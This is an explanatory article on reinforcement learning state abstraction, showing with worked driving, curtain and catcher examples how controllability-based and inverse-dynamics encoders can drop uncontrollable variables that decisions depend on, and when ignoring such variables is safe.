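# How controllability-based state abstractions fail on uncontrollable variables that matter for decisions

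## What controllability-based abstractions keep and discard

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents take their input from a camera, and most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Engineers therefore often place a filter between the camera and the part of the agent that chooses actions. One common filter keeps the things that the agent's actions can influence and discards the rest. It removes drifting clouds and flickering screens, as intended, but it may also remove an approaching car, because the agent does not control that either.

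### A car at a junction

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped at a junction and must cross a main road. The *state* is the full description of its situation at one moment, including its speed, the position and speed of an approaching vehicle, the rain, the clouds and the dashboard radio. The car has three *actions*: go, wait, and press the radio's button. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the car receives a *reward*, a single number. The reward is +10 for reaching the far side, −100 for a collision and −1 for each step spent at the junction. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over the actions, to every state.

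The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) sets out this standard vocabulary in full. The most important quantity here is the optimal *action value*, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*. With γ = 0.9 and a clear road, Q* is 10 for going and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for waiting. With a vehicle about to pass, Q* is −100 for going and still 8 for waiting, provided the road is clear one step later.

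The car's software receives images rather than the state in this tidy form. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026), a method for robots that plan from camera pictures, uses colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers per image. Its encoder turns these into 192 numbers, of which the planner uses only 128. A mapping of this kind is a *state abstraction*. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) defines it as a function φ that sends each true state to an abstract state, on which the agent bases its actions.

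Agents that learn directly from raw images need more data as scenes grow more complex, and small changes in scenery degrade their performance. State abstraction addresses these problems by discarding details that don't matter for the task. In Echchahed and Castro's example of driving through a city, the abstraction can discard the colour of the buildings but must keep the positions of vehicles and the state of the traffic lights. They add that keeping too much information slows learning, while keeping too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy.

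### Why control is an attractive test

Actions can guide what a representation keeps without the drawbacks of reward. The agent's software records every action, so each pair of consecutive images is automatically labeled with the action taken between them. Reward may arrive only at the end of a long task, and a representation shaped by one reward is tied to one task. Engineers also often want to train the encoder before they have settled on a task.

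*State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018), an overview aimed mainly at robotics, already described the features worth learning as few in number, changing over time and responsive to the agent's actions. It treated reward as optional.

Byrd and colleagues write the underlying assumption as an equation. Split the state s into a controllable part c and an uncontrollable part u, and let a prime mark the next step. Then

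p(s′ | s, a) = p(c′ | c, a) · p(u′ | u)

The action a appears only in the first factor. The uncontrollable part u, also called exogenous, evolves on its own, and Byrd and colleagues assume that visual distractors belong to it. If the assumption holds, an encoder that extracts the controllable part c and drops u removes every moving background without needing a list of them in advance.

### The inverse dynamics model

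The program has to infer which pixels belong to c, usually with an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action from the observations before and after it. A forward model instead predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses an inverse model to obtain features for a curiosity-driven agent.

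An encoder φ, which is a neural network, first turns the image before the action and the image after it into two short vectors. A second network, g, receives those two vectors and nothing else, and outputs a guess at the action:

âₜ = g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

Training compares the guess with the action on record. Where the actions form a short list, as at the junction, g outputs a probability for each of them, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Where the action is a continuous quantity, such as the pressure on a pedal, Byrd and colleagues use the squared error:

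L = (aₜ − âₜ)²

Gradient descent then adjusts both networks to lower the loss, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps g predict the action. The agent afterwards chooses its actions from φ(s). The same loss is also used in current world models, which learn to predict future states or observations from present ones and the agent's actions. A world model trained only to predict its own vectors can succeed trivially by mapping every image to the same vector. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) relies on the inverse loss to prevent this.

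At the junction, a rise in the car's own speed identifies "go", and a newly lit display identifies the radio button. The clouds identify nothing, since they drift in the same way whatever the car does. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Under the factored equation above, the probability of action a, given the states before and after, is

p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(c′ | c, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(c′ | c, b)

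where π is the policy that collected the data and b runs over all the actions. The factor p(u′ | u) stood in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it has cancelled. If π also chose its actions without regard to u, as a random policy does, u has vanished from the right-hand side altogether, and the best possible guess needs only c and c′. Recordings of a careful driver are a little different. That driver waits *because* a vehicle is coming, which makes the vehicle a clue to the action, though a redundant one wherever the car's own speed already gives the action away.

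The inverse loss does not require the encoder to discard the clouds, because keeping them does not raise the loss. But keeping them does not lower it either, so an encoder that outputs only a few numbers will tend to use them for something else. To add explicit pressure, Byrd and colleagues split the encoder's output into two blocks and apply the inverse loss to the first. A second predictor is trained to recover the action from the other block, while the encoder is trained to make that predictor fail. The planner reads only the first block.

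Pathak and colleagues argued that a good feature space should cover what the agent controls and also what it cannot control but can be affected by, such as a vehicle with another driver. It should leave out only things like leaves moving in the wind. The inverse loss does not ensure this, because a crossing vehicle alters the motion of the agent's car only if the two collide. Until then, the vehicle is no more useful than the leaves for recovering the action.

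### Controllable, reward-relevant, decision-relevant

Three properties of a variable are easy to confuse. It is *controllable* if the agent's actions influence it. It is *reward-relevant* if present or future reward depends on it. It is *decision-relevant* if a change in its value can change which action is best. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a scene by the first two properties, which gives four groups. The third property needs a separate axis, as the rain example shows.

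Rain can matter in two ways. It can make the car pull away more slowly, so that a gap in traffic that is long enough on a dry day is too short on a wet one. It can also change the reward without affecting the car's grip. Suppose a shower lasts only for the current step and takes 2 points off that step's reward whatever the car does. When the road is clear, going is worth 10 and waiting 8 in dry weather, and 8 and 6 in the shower. The reward depends on the rain, but going is still better by 2 points.

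| Item in the scene | Controllable | Reward-relevant | Decision-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Crossing vehicle that holds its course | no | yes | yes |
| Rain that makes the road slippery | no | yes | yes |
| Rain that only takes a fixed sum off the reward | no | yes | no |
| Drifting clouds | no | no | no |
| Radio | yes | no | no |

Every decision-relevant variable is also reward-relevant, because the best action can change only if some action's value changes. But whether a variable is controllable (first column) does not determine whether it is decision-relevant (third column). The agent can control the radio, which is irrelevant to its decision, but not the crossing vehicle, which is vital to it.

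The third column rests on the principle that a choice depends only on how the consequences of the actions differ. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) builds a method on this principle. Whatever all the candidate actions share, such as the 2 points lost to the shower, cancels when the agent compares them. The paper lists lighting, weather and other agents among the things that can take up a predictive model's capacity even though the current action doesn't affect them. The agent may still need to observe these things. The crossing vehicle follows the same path whether the car goes or waits, but its position changes going from 2 points better than waiting to 108 points worse. The method removes only the shared part of the *predicted futures*, and its model still receives the whole state as input.

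Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, gave the formal counterpart of the third column. They call a set of variables policy-irrelevant in a state if some optimal policy takes the same action there for every value those variables could have. Whether a set is irrelevant can vary from state to state. In their taxi problem, the passenger's destination makes no difference until the passenger is in the taxi, and then it determines the route. Irrelevance also can't be checked one variable at a time. If a camera and a radar both report the crossing vehicle, the car can ignore either one, but not both.

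### Sufficient representations

An abstraction *aliases* two states when it gives them the same representation. Some aliasing is the whole point of the exercise, so what matters is which states get merged. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define two standards:

- A representation is *policy-sufficient* if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that the optimal policy is the same in s₁ and s₂.
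- It is *value-sufficient* if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

Value-sufficiency implies policy-sufficiency, because the action values determine the best action, but the converse is false. An encoder that omits the fixed-sum rain merges a state with action values 10 and 8 and a state with values 8 and 6. The best action is the same in both, so the encoder is policy-sufficient but not value-sufficient. An encoder that omits the crossing vehicle merges a state with values 10 and 8 and a state with values −100 and 8. The best action differs between them, so this encoder is neither policy-sufficient nor value-sufficient. An agent using it must treat both states alike, so it either pulls out in front of traffic some of the time or waits at an empty road.

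If an abstraction merges states that share a best action but differ in value, the agent can still represent a good policy but may be unable to learn it. Jong and Stone give a small example, following an earlier observation by McCallum. One action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state from which the agent can collect 3. The other gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state from which it can collect only 1 more. The same action is optimal in both later states, so a good policy need not distinguish them. But if they are merged, the learner assigns them a single value v, compares 0 + v with 1 + v, and picks the second action, which earns a total of 2 instead of 3. Li, Walsh and Littman proved in 2006 that value-sufficiency prevents this failure for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q* from experience.

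The guarantee requires a value-sufficient encoder to retain the fixed-sum rain, although the car doesn't need it. In Jong and Stone's example, the agent's choice determines which of the merged states it reaches, whereas no action causes the rain. This is one reason an abstraction can sometimes discard the weather without harm, provided that the weather meets certain conditions on how it enters the reward and the car's motion.

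Both standards are relative to a set of reward functions. For example, a car has to detect clouds if its job is to photograph them. An encoder trained on actions alone gets no information about the job, but the job determines whether its output is sufficient.

### Two ways to go wrong

The more serious error is to discard a variable the agent must react to, such as the crossing vehicle or the colour of a stoplight, which is Rakelly and colleagues' example. A better inverse model does not help, since they prove that features can identify every action and still be insufficient. Slippery rain is less clear-cut. The wet road changes how the car responds to the pedals, so the rain may help to recover the action, but it also breaks the split between c and u. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that limit in their own method, which assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable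 part and would need an extension to handle a person working beside the robot. The Denoised MDP (2022) would also discard the vehicle, because it treats information as useful only if it is both controllable and related to reward. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), it tends to overlook uncontrollable factors even where they influence the reward.

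The opposite error is to keep a *distractor*, a variable that changes in the observations but isn't decision-relevant. A controllability-based abstraction keeps the radio because the agent can control it. A filter that keeps whatever predicts reward would improve on this by dropping the radio and restoring the crossing vehicle, but it would also keep the rain, a distractor that only takes 2 points off the reward. If the radio happened to be on during training drives only when the roads were quiet, it would also predict reward, and the filter would keep it too.

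## Catching a falling fruit with features that predict the action

In the video game *catcher*, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top. The player's moves shift the paddle but don't affect the fruit. Rakelly and colleagues used this game to test whether an agent can play well with features trained only to identify its actions. The experiment follows from a proof that such features are not guaranteed to be enough.

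### Three objectives

The proof uses *mutual information*. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain a variable X is, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Write Zₜ for the representation of the state at time t, and Aₜ for the action taken then. Rakelly and colleagues compare three objectives, each of which stands for a family of published methods:

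- **Forward information**, J_fwd = I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ). The present representation and the action should together reveal as much as possible about the next representation.
- **State-only information**, J_state = I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ). The present representation should reveal as much as possible about the one k steps later, without help from the action.
- **Inverse information**, J_inv = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ) = H(Aₜ | Zₜ) − H(Aₜ | Zₜ, Zₜ₊ₖ). The present and later representations should together reveal the action. Training an inverse dynamics model is one way to maximize this quantity.

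Several representations can maximize the same objective, and training may end at any of them, so an objective counts as sufficient only if all of them are sufficient. The analysis also assumes data that cover every state and models of unlimited accuracy, so poor training can't cause a failure.

### A car that cannot see the stoplight

The counterexample to the inverse objective has two states, s₀ and s₁, that call for different actions. In an account for general readers, Rakelly and colleagues present it as a car at a stoplight. Written out with a reward of 1 for obeying the light, it looks like this:

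| Present state | Action | Next state | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, red light ahead | stop | standing at a red light | 1 |
| s₀, red light ahead | go | past a red light | 0 |
| s₁, green light ahead | stop | standing at a green light | 0 |
| s₁, green light ahead | go | past a green light | 1 |

An encoder can alias s₀ and s₁ while distinguishing the four later states. If the driver in the training data stops at random half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the action before the outcome is known. The outcome removes that uncertainty, because a standing car has stopped and a car past the light has gone. So J_inv = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely actions. An encoder that also distinguishes red from green scores 1 bit too, so the objective does not favor it.

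A car that cannot distinguish the lights must stop with the same probability p at each one. If half the lights are red, its average reward is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. Rakelly and colleagues computed the returns with value iteration, an exact planning method, and got 0.5 with the aliased states and 1.0 with the full state.

Adding the term I(Rₜ; Zₜ), so that the representation also predicts the reward, doesn't fix the problem, because Rₜ is the reward for the *present* state. A car approaching the light receives no reward whether the light is red or green, so the aliased representation predicts its reward perfectly. The added term does force the encoder to separate "standing at a red light" from "standing at a green light", which have different rewards, but by then the car has already made its choice. The states s₀ and s₁ differ in the future reward that each action will bring,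 which the added term doesn't measure. The same problem arises with the fruit, because the reward is zero while the fruit is in the air, wherever it is.

### The experiment

In the version of *catcher* that Rakelly and colleagues used, a catch brings a positive reward, a miss brings a negative one, and the episode ends after one piece of fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions from a player that moved at random, enough to cover the game's states and include some accidental catches. They then trained a convolutional network to turn each 64-by-64-pixel image into 256 numbers.

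For the inverse objective, a single linear layer predicted the action from the representations of two successive images. This loss alone does not force a network to discard any information, so training also included an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the representation contains about the image, tuned to keep the predictions as accurate as before. The other two objectives used contrastive training, in which the network learns to pick the true next representation out of a set of wrong ones.

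They then froze the encoder's weights and trained an agent on top of the encoder with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained another agent end to end, from the images and the reward alone.

The agent with inverse features learned more slowly than the agent with forward features, and its return levelled off at a lower value. To see why, the researchers trained a separate decoder to read the fruit's position from each frozen representation. The decoder's error was high for the inverse features and low for the forward features. The inverse features still held some information about the fruit's position, since the agent improved with practice, but not enough to locate it precisely.

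The poor play could have come from the learning algorithm, since Jong and Stone's example showed that a representation can be rich enough to express a good policy and still keep a learning algorithm from finding it. To test this, the researchers took near-optimal action values from an agent that could see the true positions and trained a network to predict them from the frozen features. Play with the inverse features was still poor, which suggests that the features lacked necessary information and that the learning algorithm was not at fault. The average error in the action values was about the same for good and bad features, however. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states are enough to spoil the policy.

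The other check replaced the random player with an optimal one. An optimal player moves towards the fruit, so the fruit's position helps predict the action. The inverse features could still lose that position, and the agent still played badly. This is probably because, as with the careful driver, the information is redundant. The paddle's shift between two images already shows which action was taken.

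### Ten circles and a gripper

The argument for controllability is that it filters out clutter, so Rakelly and colleagues replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step. The end-to-end agent now made no progress, which shows why engineers want such a filter. The agent using forward features still played well, but the one using inverse features did even worse than it had on the plain background.

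Rakelly and colleagues suggest that a representation trained on an insufficient objective may encode the circles instead of the information the agent needs. On a plain background, the picture contains little besides the paddle and the fruit, so the representation may keep some information about the fruit by accident. With ten circles added, the fruit is one of eleven objects that don't help identify the action. The inverse features therefore did worse with the circles present, even though people choose such features to handle distracting backgrounds.

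The state-only objective fails in the opposite way, by losing something the agent controls completely. In a variant called *catcher-grip*, the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action determines whether it is open at the next step. When a random player produces the data, the gripper's current position doesn't help predict its next one, so the state-only objective doesn't reward representing it. A decoder could recover the gripper's position only about as well as chance. At best, the agent could move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

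In the matching proof, a driver reaches a city by turning left then right, or right then left. With random turns in the data, the two halfway points lead to the same places equally often, so an encoder can represent them identically without lowering J_state. But each point needs a different second turn, so merging them again cuts the return from 1.0 to 0.5. Fruit falls predictably whatever the player does, and in plain *catcher* the state-only features did not have this problem.

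### Predicting actions over several steps

An inverse model that compares neighbouring images can miss things that matter only later. A wall on the far side of a room, for example, has no effect on the agent's next step, so it doesn't help to identify the action. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the encoder to predict the *first* action on the way from the present observation to one several steps later. The wall then helps with the prediction, because it changes how the route to a point behind it begins. The method aims to keep whatever the agent controls and whatever affects that control, such as an obstacle in the path of a robot arm. It discards everything that never interacts with the agent.

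A longer horizon recovers the wall but not the fruit, because a wall stops the agent, whereas the paddle moves the same way wherever the fruit is. If the player moves at random, the fruit's motion therefore cancels in Bayes' rule over 20 steps, just as the clouds' motion did over one. The episode ends when the fruit meets the paddle, so no later image records the effect. The fruit matters only through the reward, which an inverse model never receives. The counterexample to J_inv, whose formula already allows any k, therefore still holds with a longer horizon.

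The cancellation requires a player that ignores the fruit. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, point out that the guarantees for inverse models depend on data of this kind. They propose an agent that seeks *empowerment*, the ability to bring about many distinguishable outcomes, and analyse the features it learns. In one of their examples, a door is open or locked by chance. The features that describe what the agent can do next must include the door's state, because it determines where the agent can go. Under their distinction, a fruit that changes only the score is irrelevant to control.

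*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes cases in which multi-step prediction over long horizons misses part of what the agent does control.

### A goal that the encoder leaves out

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, extend the horizon by another route, which they call *action-bisimulation*. They first train a one-step inverse encoder ψ. Then they define a distance between states by recursion. In a deterministic world, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, it reads

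d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − λ) · ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖ + λ · Eₐ[d(s₁′, s₂′)]

where Eₐ is the average over random actions, and s₁′ and s₂′ are the states to which the same action leads. Two states are far apart if their one-step features differ now or will differ later. A second encoder learns to reproduce these distances. In a grid world, it responds to obstacles several cells away, while the one-step encoder responds only to those next to the agent.

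The recursion cannot add anything that ψ leaves out entirely. If two *catcher* screens differ only in the position of the fruit, their one-step features are equal, so the first term is zero. After any action the screens still differ only in the fruit, so every later term is zero too. Rudolph and colleagues prove more generally that, under random actions, the final representation has no mutual information with features that neither affect the controllable part of the state nor respond to it.

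In an appendix, they discuss tasks whose goal is part of the state, such as a target that appears in a different place each time. The agent doesn't control the target, so the encoder will not represent it. They accept that their representation is therefore not sufficient for every task, and say that the limitation may affect any method based on controllability. They mention two possible remedies, a separate channel for task information or a reward-based representation on top of the first one. The simplest remedy, which they used themselves, is to let reward training change the encoder.

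### Letting the reward change the encoder

That is a serious reply to the *catcher* result. Rakelly and colleagues say they ask whether an objective is sufficient alone, not whether it helps when added to reward training. Rudolph and colleagues tested the second use, and it worked well. In a maze task, their agent reached a final return of −30.8, compared with −128.4 for an agent without pretraining. The one-step inverse encoder did about as well, at −29.7. The multi-step inverse encoder reached only −127.9, which they attribute to the random data, because the final position after many random moves is little help in predicting the first move.

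These tasks, however, are easier for controllability-based methods than *catcher* is. Their obstacles stand still and block the agent, so even a reward-free encoder benefits from representing them. In the grid task the goal is always the centre, so an agent can learn to go there without representing a goal. None of the tasks has an object that matters for decisions, moves on its own and does not affect the agent's motion.

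Unfreezing the encoder in *catcher* would require the network to learn the fruit's position from pixels, with only the reward as a training signal. The end-to-end agent failed at a similar problem when the ten circles were present. Starting with an encoder that already locates the paddle might make the problem easier, but the *catcher* experiments didn't test this because they kept the encoder frozen throughout. Unfreezing would also tie the encoder to one task again.

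A compromise is to train on both signals from the start. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) combines inverse information with reward prediction, and alternates between improving its model and its policy. In the stoplight example, however, if the reward term covers only the present step, the combined objective can reach its maximum even when the representation omits the light's colour.

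If the encoder stays frozen, an inverse loss can help bring out information that its features contain, but nothing built on top of the encoder can restore what it has lost. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) gives an example from a different task, balancing a pole on a cart. It adds a small layer, trained with an inverse loss, to a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The resulting controllers succeeded every time with the encoder iBOT, but with DINOv2, another widely used encoder, no version gave a linear controller that could keep the pole up.

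### Keeping everything predictable

The other solution is to switch to the forward objective, which Rakelly and colleagues prove sufficient. The present state affects the return only through the states that follow it. If the representation and the action carry as much information about the next state as the full state and the action do, they also carry as much information about everything that depends on the next state, including the return. The expected return of each action is therefore the same whether computed from the representation or from the full state, so two states with the same representation must have the same action values. The proof doesn't depend on a particular reward, so it holds for every reward that is a function of the state. In *catcher*, the position of the fruit in one image largely determines its position in the next, so an encoder that omits this position scores lower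 on the forward objective.

The drawback is that the encoder must keep everything that is predictable. In driving, Rakelly and colleagues note, that includes objects that are on neither the road nor the sidewalk. The circles that changed at every step were an easy test for the forward objective because it can drop unpredictable noise. In a harder version, the circles bounced around the screen predictably. The forward features still worked, but Rakelly and colleagues expect that with a more complex background, a network of limited size might represent the background and miss the fruit. The forward objective therefore recovers the fruit but gives up much of the filtering that motivated controllability.

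Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation could serve every task equally well. Almost any predictable variable matters under some reward. Clouds, for example, matter to a car rewarded for photographing them. A designer therefore has to know or assume something about the reward before discarding a variable.

The guarantee also has a gap, which they acknowledge. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at each step, and an agent earns a reward for immediately pressing the matching button. The current colour determines the best action but doesn't help predict the next state, so features learned with a forward objective can leave it out. The proof doesn't cover this case because the reward depends on the action as well as the state.

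### Later tests

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a task of just this kind. In images of 12 by 12 pixels, a small patch in one corner shows one of two values, chosen at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward if its action matches. The background changes in a regular, predictable way. After training, a linear classifier tried to read the patch from the frozen representation, with these average results over three runs:

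| What the encoder learned to predict | Accuracy (chance is 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Next representation, without the action | 0.51 |
| Next representation, given the action | 0.52 |
| Action, with random actions in the data | 0.52 |
| The image itself | 1.00 |
| Next representation and reward | 1.00 |

The second row confirms the gap in the forward guarantee. Increasing the representation to 1,024 numbers hardly helped the encoder that predicted without the action, which still reached an accuracy of only 0.56. With rewards on 2% of the transitions, accuracy rose to 0.77, and with rewards on 5% it reached 1.00. This doesn't contradict the stoplight result, because in Pendharkar's task the patch determines the reward of the same step, while at the stoplight the reward comes a step later.

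The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because nothing in these images moves in response to the action, so an inverse model trained on random actions had nothing to learn from. When the actions in the data usually matched the patch, the inverse model kept the patch, with an accuracy of 1.00. Training on the optimal player's data did not have this effect in *catcher*, probably because the paddle there reveals the action, while the patch is the only clue to the action in Pendharkar's images.

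Pendharkar repeated the decoding half of the *catcher* test but trained no agents to play. An older paper, *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018), did measure play. Its agent moved a small square to a goal while a bar drifted at random and sent the square back to the start whenever they touched. An encoder for controllable factors left the bar out of its reconstructions. Sawada then added a second network for the uncontrollable objects and froze both networks. Averaged over ten trials, the agent with both networks reached the goal in fewer steps than the agent with controllable features alone. However, the second network cannot distinguish a dangerous bar from a harmless one, so it would also encode distractors.

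*Sensorimotor World Models* reports the same kind of loss in a newer system, where a dot moving independently of the agent drops out of the representation. But all these scenes are tiny, and their designers chose what would matter in them. Freezing the encoder lets an experimenter trace bad play to missing features, and a toy game can show that the failure occurs in practice as well as in theory. Neither can show how often real scenes contain an object that is decisive but doesn't affect the agent's own motion, or how much information about such an object a large network would keep by accident. Good benchmark scores don't settle these questions either, because, as Rakelly and colleagues warn, an insufficient objective may do well in simulation and then fail on a real system in which different things matter.

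## When the weather can be ignored and when it cannot

Before discarding uncontrollable variables, a designer has to assume something about how they affect the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) state this assumption precisely in *Denoised MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards. Their method learns a smaller MDP that leaves out whatever the agent can safely ignore. However, their opening example does not satisfy their assumption.

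### The curtain

Wang and colleagues illustrate four types of information with a scene in which a person wakes up and opens the curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The movement scares away a bird, and far off a jet plane crosses the sky. The curtain and the bird are controllable, but only the curtain and the weather affect the reward. They conclude that optimal control depends only on information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward, which here is the curtain, and they treat the other three types as noise. The weather can be ignored in this case because opening the curtain is the best plan however much sun there is.

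That is true of the curtain, but as a general rule it would fail at the junction and the stoplight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sailor should not ignore the wind and that traffic lights matter when driving, and they limit the rule to uncontrollable variables that meet a stricter condition.

### The condition behind the rule

Wang and colleagues write x for the part of the state that the agent must keep and y for the uncontrollable part that it can drop. The condition has three parts:

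1. y evolves alone, so its next value depends only on its present value: p(y′ | y).
2. y does not affect x, whose next value depends only on x and the action: p(x′ | x, a).
3. y enters the reward only as an added term: r = r_x(x, a) + r_y(y).

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues include the third part in the definition of "uncontrollable". Their definition is therefore narrower than the ordinary one, "unaffected by actions".

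If all three hold, the optimal action values split in the same way as the reward:

Q*(x, y, a) = Q*(x, a) + V(y)

Here Q*(x, a) is the action value in a smaller task that contains only x and pays only r_x, and V(y) is the expected discounted sum of all present and future r_y. The proof works backwards from the last step, a method that Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, used for a more general result. With one step left, the action value is just the reward, which is a sum by assumption. Now suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left, and write U(x) for the highest value of Q*(x, a) over the actions. With h steps left,

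Q_h(x, y, a) = r_x(x, a) + r_y(y) + γ E[U_{h−1}(x′) + V_{h−1}(y′)]

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the terms can be regrouped:

Q_h(x, y, a) = { r_x(x, a) + γ E[U_{h−1}(x′) | x, a] } + { r_y(y) + γ E[V_{h−1}(y′) | y] }

The first bracket is Q_h(x, a) and the second is V_h(y). The second doesn't depend on the action a, so y adds the same amount to the value of every action and never changes which action is best.

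The shower that takes 2 points off the current step's reward is an example. V(y) is −2 during the shower and 0 otherwise, so the values of going and waiting both fall by 2 points.

Wind breaks the second part of the condition because it moves the boat, which puts y in the first bracket. A traffic light breaks the third part. In the stoplight example of Rakelly and colleagues, stopping eventually earns 1 point more than going if the light is red, and 1 point less if it is green. An added term can't produce this pattern, because it would leave the difference between stopping and going the same for both colors.

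### Two further limits

Wang and colleagues claim the result only for agents that maximize expected return. An agent with a different aim may need y even if all three parts of the condition hold. Suppose an agent wants the best chance of finishing a task with at least 3 points. One action gives 3 points for certain, and the other gives 6 or −2 with equal chance, which is 2 on average. In dry weather, the agent should take the certain points because they always reach the target. A shower takes 2 points off the result of either action, so the certain action leaves 1 point and always fails, while the gamble leaves 4 points half the time. The agent should therefore gamble when it rains. An agent that maximizes expected return would take the certain points in both cases.

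The derivation also assumes that the agent cannot end the rewards from y early. At the junction it can, because the episode ends when the car has crossed. Suppose going now has about a 3% risk of collision, which lowers its value from 10 to 7, and the road will be clear one step later. In dry weather, waiting is better, because it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Now suppose steady rain subtracts 2 points from the reward at every step. Going is then worth 7 − 2 = 5 and waiting is worth −1 − 2 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 4.2, so the car should go now despite the risk.

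This rain doesn't affect the car's grip, and the penalty at any single step is the same whatever the car does. The rain still changes the decision, because crossing ends the penalties. The total penalty for the episode is −2 times the number of steps the car takes, which depends on its actions. Dietterich and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed number of steps, which excludes this case.

### A product instead of a sum

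Let x be 1 if the curtain is open and 0 if it is closed, and let y be the amount of sunlight outside, from 0 to 1. The light that enters the room is x · y. Opening the curtain adds 1 unit of light in full sun and nothing in the dark. If the light were a sum of x and y instead, opening the curtain would add the same amount in both cases. The weather therefore fails the third part of the condition. Sunlight through a skylight would satisfy it, because it adds the same amount of light whether the curtain is open or closed.

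Ignoring the weather is safe here because the amount of sunlight can't be negative, so opening the curtain never makes the room darker. Opening it is the best action in every weather, although on a dark morning leaving it closed is just as good. A representation that contains only the curtain is therefore policy-sufficient, but it isn't value-sufficient, because the action values depend on the sun.

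Ignoring the weather is no longer safe if opening the curtain reduces the reward. Suppose the weather and the way the curtain moves are the same as in the original example, but opening the curtain reduces the reward by 0.4. The curtain is closed every morning, and sunlight is 1 or 0 with equal chance. An agent that sees the weather opens the curtain only on sunny mornings. It earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on those and 0 on the others, an average of 0.3. An agent that can't see the weather and opens the curtain with probability p earns 0.5p − 0.4p = 0.1p on average. Its best policy is to always open the curtain, which earns 0.1, so it loses two-thirds of the available reward by ignoring the weather.

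| Cost of opening | Average reward if the agent sees the weather | Best average reward if it does not | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for opening the curtain is 1, the weather stops mattering again, because leaving the curtain closed is at least as good as opening it on any morning. In general, an agent can ignore y if, for each x, some action is best whatever the value of y. Jong and Stone called this policy irrelevance. An additive reward guarantees it by keeping the difference between actions fixed as y changes. With no penalty, the difference between opening and not opening is 1 or 0, which is never negative. With a penalty of 0.4, the difference is 0.6 or −0.4, so the agent needs to know the weather.

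Wang and colleagues' method looks for a split into x and y that explains the observations and rewards, with as little information in x as possible. If the reward is a product, no split with the weather in y can explain it exactly, so an accurate model would have to put the weather in x with the curtain, even when opening the curtain carries no penalty. The same goes for a traffic light or a crossing vehicle that can collide with the car. The rule as people usually quote it, "controllable and reward-relevant", is more dangerous than the theorem behind it because it excludes all of these variables, whereas the mathematical definition of x allows variables that the action doesn't influence. In practice, the training also penalises information in x, so an imperfect model could still leave out something the agent needs.

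### The objection from IFactor

In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) present IFactor, a world model that gives the policy every variable that influences the reward, directly or through other variables, whether or not the agent can control it. They reject the conclusion that a policy needs only the controllable ones. In their driving example, the driver controls the car's speed, position and direction, which all affect the reward. Surrounding vehicles and the weather also affect the reward, but the driver can't control them. IFactor keeps both groups. It leaves out the distant scenery, and also the music and the air conditioning, even though the driver controls them.

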